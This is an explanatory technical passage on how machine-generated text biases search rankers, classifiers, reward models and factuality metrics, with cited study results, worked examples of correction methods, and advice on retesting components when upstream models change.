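A chain becomes a loop if a service's output affects its own later inputs. Source bias, a search ranker's tendency to rank machine-written pages higher, could start such a loop. Those pages would get more readers, which would give publishers a reason to write more pages with models. The ranker would then choose from an index with more machine text, and if its developers retrained it on clicks, its training data would change too.

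An invented model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 24% of an index is machine-written and the ranker's preference multiplies the odds of a machine-written result by 1.5. About 32% of the results people see are then machine-written. If publishers replace a fifth of the index each year with the same mix they see in the results, the machine share of the index is 26% after one year and 33% after five. In this model, any lasting preference for machine text ends with an index written entirely by machines, because nothing counteracts it. Real publishers also respond to costs, readers' preferences and search engines' rules.

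Some rankers might not start the loop. In tests by Huang and colleagues, keyword rankers favoured human passages when people wrote the queries, which would lower the machine share in the same model. The link between ranking and publishing is also an assumption, even in papers that warn about feedback. Huang and colleagues, for example, mention the loop in their 2026 paper as a reason to care about source bias, but their experiments measure only the ranker's preference.

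#### What the simulations did

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated a system that answers questions by searching a collection and giving the results to a language model. They added the model's answers to the collection and repeated the process for ten rounds. They used 200 questions from each of four datasets, and five models wrote answers. The search methods stayed the same throughout.

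Adding the first machine-written answers often improved search. On TriviaQA, the keyword ranker BM25 placed a text with the correct answer in the top five for 62.5% of questions before the addition and 82.0% after it. But from the first round to the last, this measure fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA across the search methods. The quality of the models' final answers stayed roughly the same, possibly because a model can often answer from what it learned in training. A company that monitored only the final answers would have missed the decline in search.

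Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 search queries. They then added one machine-written page per query in each of 20 rounds, until machine text made up 67% of the pages. GPT-5-nano, instructed to act as a search optimisation specialist, wrote each added page by combining several of the original ones.

| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language model as ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model as ranker |
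|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At the end, about eight of the top ten results were machine-written, where a neutral ranker would have shown 6.7. Answers stayed about as accurate but relied mostly on machine-written sources. Yu and colleagues consider this fragile because the loss of human sources doesn't show up in accuracy.

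The higher ranking of these pages is not clear evidence of source bias, because many may have deserved their places. A model judge rated 66.8% of the machine-written pages factually correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. The researchers also told GPT-5-nano to use rare keywords from the original pages. This probably explains why BM25 favoured the machine-written pages, although it had favoured human text over plain rewrites in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Whether a ranker favours human or machine text can thus depend on what the machine text was written to achieve.

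In a second experiment, the machine-written pages contained deliberate factual errors, and both rankers mostly kept them out of the top ten. When these pages were 67% of all pages, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten and 0.1% of the language model's. The loop would therefore be weaker for machine text that is bad in ways a ranker can detect. The errors may not be the only reason these pages ranked low, because GPT-5-nano also wrote them without using the original pages, unlike the first set.

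Neither simulation includes publishers who react to rankings. Yu and colleagues added pages on a fixed schedule, and Chen and colleagues added new answers in every round whether or not earlier ones had ranked well. The results show what rankers do as machine text accumulates, but they don't test whether high rankings lead to more machine text.

#### Field evidence

Yu and colleagues list validation on the live web as future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured the full loop in a real search engine. The growth of machine text on the web is not enough to show that the loop exists, because models make writing easier and publishers would probably use them even if rankers did not favor machine text. Web estimates by Visokay and colleagues also put the share of machine text lower on heavily linked sites than on the least linked ones, though links are only a rough guide to a site's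 search traffic.

Better evidence would come from a search engine changing its ranking for some topics but not others. If the new ranker favoured machine text more strongly, researchers could check whether publishers' use of models then grew faster on the affected topics. They would need the search engine's records of the change and a consistent measure of the share of machine-written text before and after it.

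## Correcting a component that fails on machine-generated text

When a paired test shows that a component makes too many mistakes on machine-generated text, a developer can change the text it receives, move its threshold, correct its internal scores or retrain it. These remedies require more resources in roughly that order. Changing the input leaves the component unchanged, moving the threshold requires a few hundred labelled texts, correcting the scores requires access to the model's weights, and retraining requires a large labelled collection. Any of them can make the component worse on human-written text, so the developer has to check both kinds of input afterwards.

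### Changing the input

A few lines of code can delete bold type, headings and list markers and replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. This helps a component whose decisions change when only the formatting changes, like the reward models that preferred the bold version of the same answer. The code should process human text in the same way, or it will create a new difference between the sources. It doesn't correct for wording or length, and it can remove meaning. Deleting quotation marks, for example, may remove the only sign that a commenter is reporting an insult rather than making one.

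Removing every feature that distinguishes human from machine text can also remove features that help the component do its task. Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true news from false using counted features, such as punctuation, word length and hedging words, and then kept only the features that did not differ significantly between false stories written by people and those written by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, accuracy on human-written false stories rose from 47.3% to 53.9%, but accuracy on human-written true stories fell from 77.1% to 71.5%, and overall accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.9%.

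If the upstream service is a summariser, the developer can have it fill in fixed fields instead of writing prose. For customer complaints, the fields could be the product, the fault, any danger to people, the date and what the customer wants. A required field for danger makes it harder for the summariser to drop the burning smell, and a "not mentioned" option means it doesn't have to invent a danger. But a form may fall outside the validated range of a classifier trained on prose. Small models can also fill in forms badly. In Zeng's relay test, a small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted a brief to JSON.

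Giving the classifier the customer's original words along with the summary restores what the summary left out. If the classifier has a length limit, the original should come first so that it is less likely to be cut off. Alternatively, the company can run the classifier on each version separately and treat a complaint as urgent if either version gets that label. The classifier then misses only the complaints it misses in both versions, but it raises every false alarm that either version causes. If the classifier does well enough on the original alone, the simplest repair is to keep giving it the original and give the summaries only to staff.

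Sometimes the original is too long, and the developer can only improve the machine version. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small open models rephrase hospital notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words, and had another model check a sample for facts. For notes of more than 2,000 words, chunking raised the share of original facts kept from 31% to 79% for Llama and from 72% to 78% for Mistral. It also slightly lowered the share of claims in the output that the original supported, from 90% to 87% for Llama and from 96% to 94% for Mistral. A model that sees one chunk may guess at context that appears in another. Chunking therefore suits a component that needs many details, but less so if an invented detail does more harm than a missing one.

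### Setting a threshold for each source

A new threshold helps if the scores on machine text have shifted but kept their order. If the component receives both human and machine text, one threshold may not suit both, so the developer can set a separate one for each.

Suppose that customers write some complaints unaided and polish others with a chatbot, and that polishing makes complaints sound calmer and lowers their urgency scores. The table gives invented error rates at two thresholds.

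| Kind of complaint | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8% missed, 10% false alarms | 4% missed, 24% false alarms |
| Polished | 15% missed, 6% false alarms | 8% missed, 11% false alarms |

With a threshold of 0.60 for unaided complaints and 0.45 for polished ones, the classifier misses 8% of urgent complaints in both groups and raises false alarms on 10% to 11% of routine ones. Choosing the right threshold requires knowing which complaints are polished. The web form doesn't record this, so the company uses a detector.

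If the detector flags 90% of polished complaints and 5% of unaided ones, the error rates change little. The miss rate on polished complaints is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, and the false alarm rate on unaided ones is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 24% = 10.7%. But a detector that works badly on complaints might flag only 40% of the polished ones and 30% of the unaided ones. The miss rate on polished complaints is then 12.2%, so the second threshold produces less than half of the intended reduction. The false alarm rate on unaided complaints rises to 14.2%, and the whole increase falls on the wrongly flagged customers, whose rate is 24%.

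These figures assume that the detector's errors are unrelated to urgency. If people write unusually plain messages in an emergency and the detector treats plain writing as a sign of a human author, its errors will be concentrated in the most urgent complaints. Detectors can also make more errors on some groups of writers than others, and the thresholds would carry that difference into the component's decisions. In a content filter, a more lenient threshold for machine text would give abusive users a reason to run their messages through a chatbot.

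Separate thresholds therefore suit fields for which the company has records of the source, such as call notes and typed complaints. Each source needs its own labelled sample. Estimating a miss rate of 8% to within 3 percentage points takes about 310 urgent complaints from that source.

### Correcting scores inside the model

A developer who has the model's weights can sometimes find the part of the calculation that responds to machine style and subtract it. This requires pairs of human-written and machine-generated texts, but usually few or no new labels. If another company runs the component and returns only a score, the developer can correct only that score.

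#### Removing a direction from passage vectors

To reduce source bias in search rankers, Huang and colleagues removed the direction in which a passage's vector tends to move when a model rewrites it. To find this direction, they subtracted each human passage's vector from its rewrite's vector, averaged the differences and scaled the average to length 1. If the result is n and a passage's vector is v, the corrected vector is

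v′ = v − (v · n) n

For example, let n be (0.6, 0.8) and let a human passage have the vector (2, 1). Its dot product with n is 2, so the corrected vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). If the rewrite's vector is (2.6, 1.8), its dot product with n is 3, and its corrected vector is also (0.8, −0.6). The two passages then get the same score for every query. In practice, rewriting doesn't always shift the vector in exactly the direction n, so the correction removes only part of the preference.

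The researchers estimated n from 1,100 pairs, none from the collection they were testing. The table gives the preference, averaged across five collections, as ΔNDSR@5, which is negative when machine-generated passages take more of the top five places.

| Retriever | Before | After | Share of the preference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.093 | −0.009 | 10% |
| RetroMAE | −0.123 | −0.059 | 48% |
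| coCondenser | −0.142 | −0.074 | 52% |
| TAS-B | −0.150 | −0.098 | 65% |
| DRAGON | −0.105 | −0.070 | 67% |

When the researchers replaced these Llama 2 rewrites with rewrites by a Qwen model, the correction still weakened the preference in 23 of 25 combinations of retriever and collection. The correction takes little compute, because a search engine can apply it once to each stored vector. However, it could lower ranking quality. The direction from human to machine passages partly matches the direction from non-relevant to relevant passages in the training data, so removing the human-to-machine direction could remove some evidence of relevance. A developer should therefore measure NDCG on the engine's own queries before and after the correction.

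#### Subtracting the effect of perplexity

Wang and colleagues correct the final score instead of the vector. Their method estimates how much a retriever's score changes for each point of perplexity (β), using 128 pairs of originals and rewrites, and then computes

corrected score = score − β × perplexity

Since β is usually negative, the formula adds more to the scores of less predictable passages. Suppose β is −0.06, a human passage has a score of 8.0 and a perplexity of 15, and its rewrite has a score of 8.3 and a perplexity of 10. Both get a corrected score of 8.9. But a garbled page with a score of 6.8 and a perplexity of 40 would get 9.2 and rank above both.

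The researchers estimated β on a web search collection and applied it to six retrievers on that collection and two others. NDCG over the top three results changed by less than 2 points in 17 of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection. The exception was a BERT retriever on a COVID-19 collection, where it fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

The correction often overshot. On a collection of scientific papers, all six retrievers slightly or moderately favoured machine text before the correction, and all six favoured human text afterwards. Four had a stronger preference than before. ANCE's Relative Delta, for example, went from −1.6% to +26.3%. On the COVID-19 collection, all six still favoured machine text after the correction, though less than before. A value of β from one collection is therefore a poor guide to another, and the developer should estimate it on passages from the engine's own index.

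#### Correcting reward models

The crudest way to correct a reward model that overrates long answers is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this penalty with two subtler methods. One uses a local regression to estimate how the model's scores depend on length, then subtracts that estimate.

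Their own method, CIRM, measures how strongly the activity of each neuron in the model correlates with five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and overlap with the words of the question. When the model scores an answer, CIRM replaces the activity of the most strongly correlated neurons with their median values from a validation set, so those neurons contribute the same amount to every answer's score. This affects fewer than 2% of the neurons.

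The table gives results for one reward model, FsfairX, on a benchmark where the model has to pick the better of two answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard pairs.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty of 0.001 points per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
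| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression gained 30 points on the hard pairs but lost 29 on the easy ones. It had replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones, and this was not visible in the overall accuracy. CIRM avoided the trade-off mainly by changing very little. On a smaller reward model, it gained 1.9 points on the hard pairs and lost 0.5 on the easy ones.

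BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, has produced larger gains. Many reward models compute an answer's score as r = w · h + b, where h is a vector that represents the answer and w is a set of weights. For each feature, such as length or confidence, BiasReducer finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. It then changes the weights to

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

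Setting λ = 1 applies to the weights the same subtraction that Huang and colleagues applied to passage vectors, and the score no longer changes with movement along C. For each feature, the researchers chose the λ that changed the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

BiasReducer uses unlabelled answers from the new source to choose which features to correct. A sample of 100 answers led to the same choice as the full set 89% of the time, and a sample of 200 did so 97% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of five reward models on three tests of stylistic and other biases, with a retraining method for comparison.

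| Test | Original | Retrained | Edited with BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Pairs where style conflicts with human preference | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Retraining still did better for two of the five models on JudgeBiasBench. Models score higher on all three tests when they ignore superficial features, so the gains on ordinary answers are probably much smaller. The fixed limit allows a small loss on those answers.

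The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, separately with the original reward model and the edited one. Its answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original and 285 after training with the edited version. A model judge rated answer quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. In the same experiment with a Llama model, the edited reward model also led to shorter answers, but quality was the same.

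### Reweighting old labelled data

If a component has to be trained again, the cheapest labelled data are the ones the developer already has. Human texts that resemble machine text can count for more in training and the others for less. The weight of a text x is

w(x) = p_machine(x) / p_human(x)

the ratio of how often the text occurs in each source. Multiplying by this ratio turns an average over human text into an average over machine text:

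Σ p_machine(x) × error(x) = Σ p_human(x) × w(x) × error(x)

The same weights let a developer estimate the component's error on machine text from old human examples, without any new labels.

Nobody can calculate how often a long text occurs, but the classifier from the two-sample test can estimate how much more or less often it occurs in machine output than in human writing. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of human and machine texts and gives a text a probability c of being machine-generated, the text's weight is c / (1 − c). A human complaint with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets 0.25. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, and the classifier shouldn't use differences that don't affect the component, such as curly apostrophes. In a mixed stream with a machine share p, the weight becomes (1 − p) + p × w(x), where w(x) is the original weight, which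 keeps ordinary human text from losing too much influence. With p = 0.25, the two complaints get weights of 1.75 and 0.81.

Reweighting changes how much each example counts but not its label, so it fails when the labelling rule has changed. In the invented essay example from earlier, 63% of the error-free human essays are strong, but the share falls to 30% once every writer has a model correct the errors. Error-free essays make up 38% of the human ones, so reweighting would give them a weight of 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, and the others zero. A scorer that counts errors would still learn that 63% of error-free essays are strong, because that is true of the human essays it learned from.

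It also fails when human and machine text barely overlap. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 labelled human comments resemble the machine text and get a weight of 50, while the other 9,900 get 0.5. The effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 9,950² / 252,475 ≈ 390

so the 10,000 comments provide about as much information as 390 equally weighted ones. If some machine texts have no human counterpart at all, no weight can help. Zhong and colleagues could almost always tell GRE essays by people from those by a model, so reweighting would probably work badly there. It is more promising when the upstream service edits human text lightly.

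### Retraining on new data

Retraining is needed when no threshold separates the classes, when the old labels are wrong for machine-generated text, or when too few old examples resemble that text. It usually requires labeled machine-generated text. A rewrite can keep the original's label if the meaning is unchanged, but people have to label it again if the labeling rule has changed.

#### Search rankers

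Changing the negatives, or non-relevant passages, that a retriever trains on can also reduce source bias. When Huang and colleagues used only passages relevant to other queries as negatives, a BERT retriever had an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.023. Adding one difficult negative per query from the whole collection, a common recipe, moved the average to −0.097. However, training without difficult negatives gave lower ranking quality than the recipes that included them, and the retriever still had a preference of −0.182 for machine text on the COVID-19 collection.

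Training a retriever on machine text can strengthen its bias toward such text. Xion and Nejdl trained copies of four retrievers on either the human passages or the machine rewrites in NQ320K, a collection of Wikipedia questions. AugTriever is a family of retrievers that learn from automatically generated queries. The table gives Relative Delta for the top result, where a negative value means a preference for machine text.

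| Retriever | Before this training | Trained on human passages | Trained on machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +17.7% | +96.4% | −49.7% |
| E5 | +51.0% | +43.7% | −5.7% |
| AugTriever, first version | −95.6% | +46.4% | +16.1% |
| AugTriever, second version | −91.3% | +32.6% | −3.6% |

In all four cases, and in all four on SciFact, the copy trained on rewrites favoured machine text more than the copy trained on human passages. Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on machine text reliably reinforces the bias, but this is too strong when the copy trained on rewrites is compared with the same retriever before training. In that comparison, five of the eight combinations moved towards machine text and three, including both AugTriever versions on NQ320K, moved towards human text.

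Human authors can lose many top rankings even if the search results stay good. Contriever ranked the relevant human passage first for 41.7% of the questions after training on human passages, but for 22.1% after training on machine rewrites. It ranked a relevant passage of either kind first for 56.3% of the questions after training on human passages and 58.8% after training on rewrites. A developer who checked only whether the top result was relevant would conclude that training on machine text was slightly better. Training on both versions of every relevant passage, with both kinds among the negatives, might avoid the problem, but Xion and Nejdl trained each copy of the model on only one kind.

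#### False-news detectors

Su and colleagues added true stories paraphrased by ChatGPT to the training data so that their detectors would not treat machine style as a sign of falsehood. They say this was inspired by adversarial training, which adds examples chosen because a model's mistaken rule fails on them.

On celebrity news, the ten detectors correctly classified 24% to 58% of the paraphrased true stories before the correction and 89% to 95% afterwards. Their accuracy on human-written false stories also rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. On political news, nine of the ten improved on human-written false stories, while RoBERTa-Base got 3 points worse.

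The researchers don't report the retrained detectors' accuracy on human-written true stories, where retraining is most likely to have reduced accuracy. The original detectors could use human style as a sign of truth. Retraining weakens that sign, so the detectors should call more human-written stories false, catching more of the false ones but wrongly flagging more of the true ones. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the detectors may do worse on stories polished by another model.

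#### Classifiers of clinical notes

Adding rephrased notes to the training data can improve a component's performance on human text. In the clinical study that compared whole notes with chunks, Liu and colleagues built a classifier to assign ICD-10 codes, which hospitals use to record diagnoses. They trained it on human notes plus notes that Mistral had rephrased in chunks, and tested it on human notes only. Micro F1 counts every code assignment equally, and macro F1 gives each code the same weight however rare it is.

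| Training data | Micro F1, all codes | Macro F1, all codes | Micro F1, rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human notes | 0.564 | 0.174 | 0.036 |
| Human and rephrased notes | 0.570 | 0.214 | 0.104 |

The 391 rare codes each appeared only ten times, so a second wording of each example probably helped the classifier learn them. An F1 of 0.104 is still too low to rely on. The test also doesn't show whether the classifier improved on machine-written notes.

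A second experiment shows a limit of retraining. Classifiers trained and tested entirely on rephrased notes predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the patient's billing group about as well as classifiers trained and tested on the human originals. For ICD-10 codes, micro F1 was 4% to 10% lower when a model had rephrased each note whole. Those classifiers were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the drop. The rephrased notes had lost details that the codes depend on, and rephrasing in chunks recovered much of the loss. If a company's paired test shows that summaries omit what the component needs, the company should therefore repair the upstream service before it pays for labels.

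### Matching the remedy to the test result

More than one row of the table may apply to a component. Missing content comes first because no later remedy can restore it. After any change, the company should repeat the paired test on items it didn't use to design the repair.

| Test result | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People who see only the machine version also give the wrong label | Pass the original text, require fields for the key facts, or have the model work in chunks | Longer inputs, or invented details |
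| The error disappears when formatting is removed from both versions | Strip formatting from all inputs | Loss of meaning that formatting carried |
| Scores shift but keep their order, and records show the source | Set a threshold for each source | Too few labelled cases to set it well |
| Scores shift but keep their order, and only a detector shows the source | Keep one threshold, unless the detector is accurate on the component's own inputs | Harm to people whom the detector mislabels |
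| A ranker places machine rewrites above equally relevant originals | Remove the shared direction from passage vectors, and use more polished negatives in the next training run | Lower ranking quality, or a new preference for human text |
| A reward model prefers the longer or bolder of two equally good answers | Edit the weights that respond to the feature | Lower accuracy where the longer answer really is better |
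| Scores lose their order, the labelling rule still holds, and many old human texts resemble the machine text | Retrain on reweighted old data | A few examples with very large weights |
| Scores lose their order, and few old human texts resemble the machine text | Label machine text from the real service and retrain on both kinds | A new shortcut, if one label is more common in machine text |
| The labelling guidelines now give wrong answers | Rewrite the guidelines, label new examples and retrain | Old labels that contradict the new rule |

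## Checking inputs in service and retesting when the upstream model changes

After the classifier passes the paired test, the company may rewrite the summariser's prompt or the provider may replace the model. The summariser will still accept a complaint and return a paragraph without any error message, but the classifier will now receive text that nobody has tested it on.

Providers announce only some model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a provider's documents may not be the one customers receive. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of Claude models on coding tasks, Sonnet 4 wrote a function that passed every test one day, but under the same model name, its new attempt the next day failed one. The researchers suspect a silent change, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain the difference.

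*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a measure of how closely an agent's preferences followed the judgements of a dated version of GPT-4o, which customers would expect to stay fixed. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model name, and concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. Their software may instead have stopped reading the replies correctly, for example after a format change. Either cause would be a reason for a developer to retest a downstream component.

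### Factuality metrics and newer summarisers

A factuality metric scores how well a summary agrees with its source document. Some metrics check whether the document implies each sentence of the summary, and others answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers. Researchers have always tested these metrics on machine-written summaries, so the tests show what happens when one generation of upstream model replaces another.

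Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people mark the errors in 2,250 summaries of news articles. On CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, they report that several metrics matched human judgement better on summaries from older networks than on summaries from pretrained models such as BART. One of these metrics, FactCC, was trained on four kinds of artificial mistake, which the researchers think were more like the older networks' errors. The caption of the results chart can be read as giving the opposite ranking, so a later study is better evidence.

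That study, *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), combined nine labelled collections into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. "Old" models predate the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. "Early Transformer" models include BERTSum and GPT-2, and the "newest" are BART, PEGASUS and T5, each trained further on summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/DM for six of the nine metrics. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

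| Metric | Old | Early Transformer | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

All nine metrics did 1.5 to 23 points worse on the newest summaries than on the old ones. QAFactEval was the best on old summaries but fifth on the newest. Tang and colleagues had set a separate threshold for each group of models, so moving the threshold would probably not have closed the gaps. They attribute the gaps to newer models making subtler errors than old models, which made obvious ones such as repetition.

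A pooled score hides this decline because 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries came from old models. QAFactEval's three scores, weighted by the number of summaries, average about 76%, compared with 61.6% on the models in use at the time.

On XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, QAFactEval's score instead rose from 60.5% on summaries from old models to 65.9% on those from the newest. A newer upstream model can therefore make a component's task harder on some kinds of text and easier on others.

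#### Metrics on language models' summaries

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same metrics on four collections with different upstream models. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the metrics, each of which judges a whole summary at once.

| Collection | Summaries written by | AlignScore (large) | Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | GPT-4o as judge |
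|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, newest group | BART, PEGASUS, T5 | 72.7% | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| RAGTruth | Models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 52.8% | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| TofuEval, meetings | Models including GPT-3.5 and Vicuna | 57.4% | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| FaithBench | Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.3% | 55.7% | 65.9% |

AlignScore fell to near chance as soon as language models wrote the summaries, while the other two held up on the first three collections. The collections also differ in subject and in who labelled them, so the upstream model may not be the only cause of the drop.

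Scores on *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) are low partly by design. The benchmark uses articles whose summaries had caused popular metrics, including GPT-4o as a judge, to disagree, and a metric will do worse on these cases than on ordinary summaries. Many of the researchers behind both studies worked at Vectara, which makes its own factuality metric.

The summarisers in these collections all date from 2024 or earlier. Evidence on newer models is thinner, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for 2026 models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested metrics on summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best metric had a correlation of 0.30 with human judgement, but with only 51 pairs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.53. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scored summaries from five models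 with four factuality measures. No model came first on all four, so a company that chose its summariser by one measure might have chosen differently with another.

A metric's scores can also rise when the summaries have not improved. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added empty stock sentences to summaries and found that this raised the scores from several metrics, including AlignScore. For some metrics, the gain was larger than the difference in scores between a less factual model and a more factual one. Such a metric could score a new summariser higher just because it ends every summary with a stock sentence. The added sentences barely changed the scores from a judge based on GPT-4o mini, but that judge sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document.

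### Detectors of machine text and new generators

Detectors of machine text, which a company may use to track how much of its input a model wrote, face the same problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical writing by two models released while the researchers were preparing the paper. Their text detector caught 27.4% of the proofs by GPT-6 Astra and 42.7% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, clearly lower rates than for earlier models. Adding 1,150 passages by the two models, about 1.5% of the training data, raised these rates to 64.5% and 59.4%. The detector flagged none of the human passages before or after.

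The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) describes a detector trained on text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The detector correctly classified 90.1% of new GPT-3.5 texts, 87.5% of GPT-4 texts and 86.8% of Claude 3 Opus texts.

A generator's release date may matter less than how closely its text resembles the detector's training data. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer generators than on older ones, probably because its training data included few of the small, older models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as detectors, and both did about as well on stories written after their training data ended as on earlier ones. However, the same two models had written the machine prose in that test, so it provides little evidence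 about text from a future model.

A detector that misses a new model's text makes the machine-written share seem to fall. Suppose that models write 40% of the complaints a company receives, and that its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it flags 39% of all complaints. If customers switch to a newer chatbot and the detector catches 60% of its text, the flagged rate drops to 27%. Correcting that rate with the old error rates gives an estimated share of 26%, although the true share is still 40%.

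### What to log and rerun

If the company logs the summariser's version, prompt and settings, it can tell which complaints a known change affected. It cannot use these logs to detect a change that the provider made without renaming the model, so it also needs a fixed set of complaints to rerun through the summariser.

The fixed set can come from the paired test and include the original complaints, their case labels and the summaries from the last version that passed. To find out which component has changed, the company can send the stored summaries to the classifier again. If the classifier's labels change by more than the usual noise, the classifier has changed. If they change only when the summariser processes the original complaints again, the summariser has changed.

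*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system, t and t+1:

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here g is the decision each version makes on an input x, so D is the share of decisions that changed. The company can use D to choose which complaints to read, but not to judge whether the new version is worse, because a change can be an improvement. D also has to be compared with the ordinary variation between runs of the same version. If 4% of 400 decisions change between two such runs and 9% change after an update, the difference is nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence that the update had an effect.

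Because the upstream model can change without notice, the company should also rerun the test set on a schedule. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends continuous tests because software that tracks only errors and delays doesn't detect a drop in quality. Frequent tests need a stricter alarm threshold. A weekly test at the usual 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with about 5% at the 0.1% level.

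A fixed set goes out of date as products, customers and people's own writing change, so *RADE* recommends testing on fresh inputs as well. If the company keeps adjusting the summariser's prompt until the fixed set passes, the set stops being independent evidence. Its labels may also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites research in which results changed substantially after people relabelled the test data, so the company should check the labels of the complaints on which the versions disagree.

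### Scores and human labels

Between reruns, the company can monitor the average and spread of the classifier's scores and the share of complaints labelled urgent. With 50,000 complaints a week, a rise in the urgent share from 10.0% to 10.5% is statistically significant but may be due only to colder weather. The alarm should therefore go off only when the change exceeds a threshold, such as two percentage points, which the company can set from the normal variation in past weeks.

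Scores can also stay the same while the classifier fails. If a new summariser starts leaving out burning smells, the classifier will confidently label those complaints routine, and a few dozen of them will not noticeably change the average score. People have to read the original complaints to find these errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that automated similarity measures understated differences in fidelity between models by a factor of up to 28, compared with human evaluators.

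People should label a random sample of all complaints, including those the classifier was confident about. A small sample detects only large failures. If the company labels 200 complaints a month and one in ten is urgent, it sees about 20 urgent ones, and an estimated miss rate of 8% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points. The fixed set can detect smaller changes, but the random sample includes kinds of complaint that the fixed set lacks.

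### Distance from the validated set

A developer can also measure how far each new input lies from the inputs on which the component passed its test. Using embeddings, the distance of a new text x from its k nearest validated texts nᵢ is

distance(x) = 1 − (1/k) × Σ cos(x, nᵢ)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. With k = 1, a new text whose cosine with its closest validated text is 0.9 gets a distance of 0.1.

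In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested how well embedding distance from the training data shows where a model stops being reliable. Their models had to tell code functions with a security flaw from repaired versions of the same functions. The researchers sorted 1,690 test functions by distance and divided them into ten equal groups. One model's accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, about what guessing would give.

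The distance was much less useful for individual functions. Its AUROC for errors was 0.593, which means that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is farther from the training data than a randomly chosen right one about 59% of the time. Random scores would give 50%. Using one model's distances to predict a different model's errors gave an AUROC of only 0.556.

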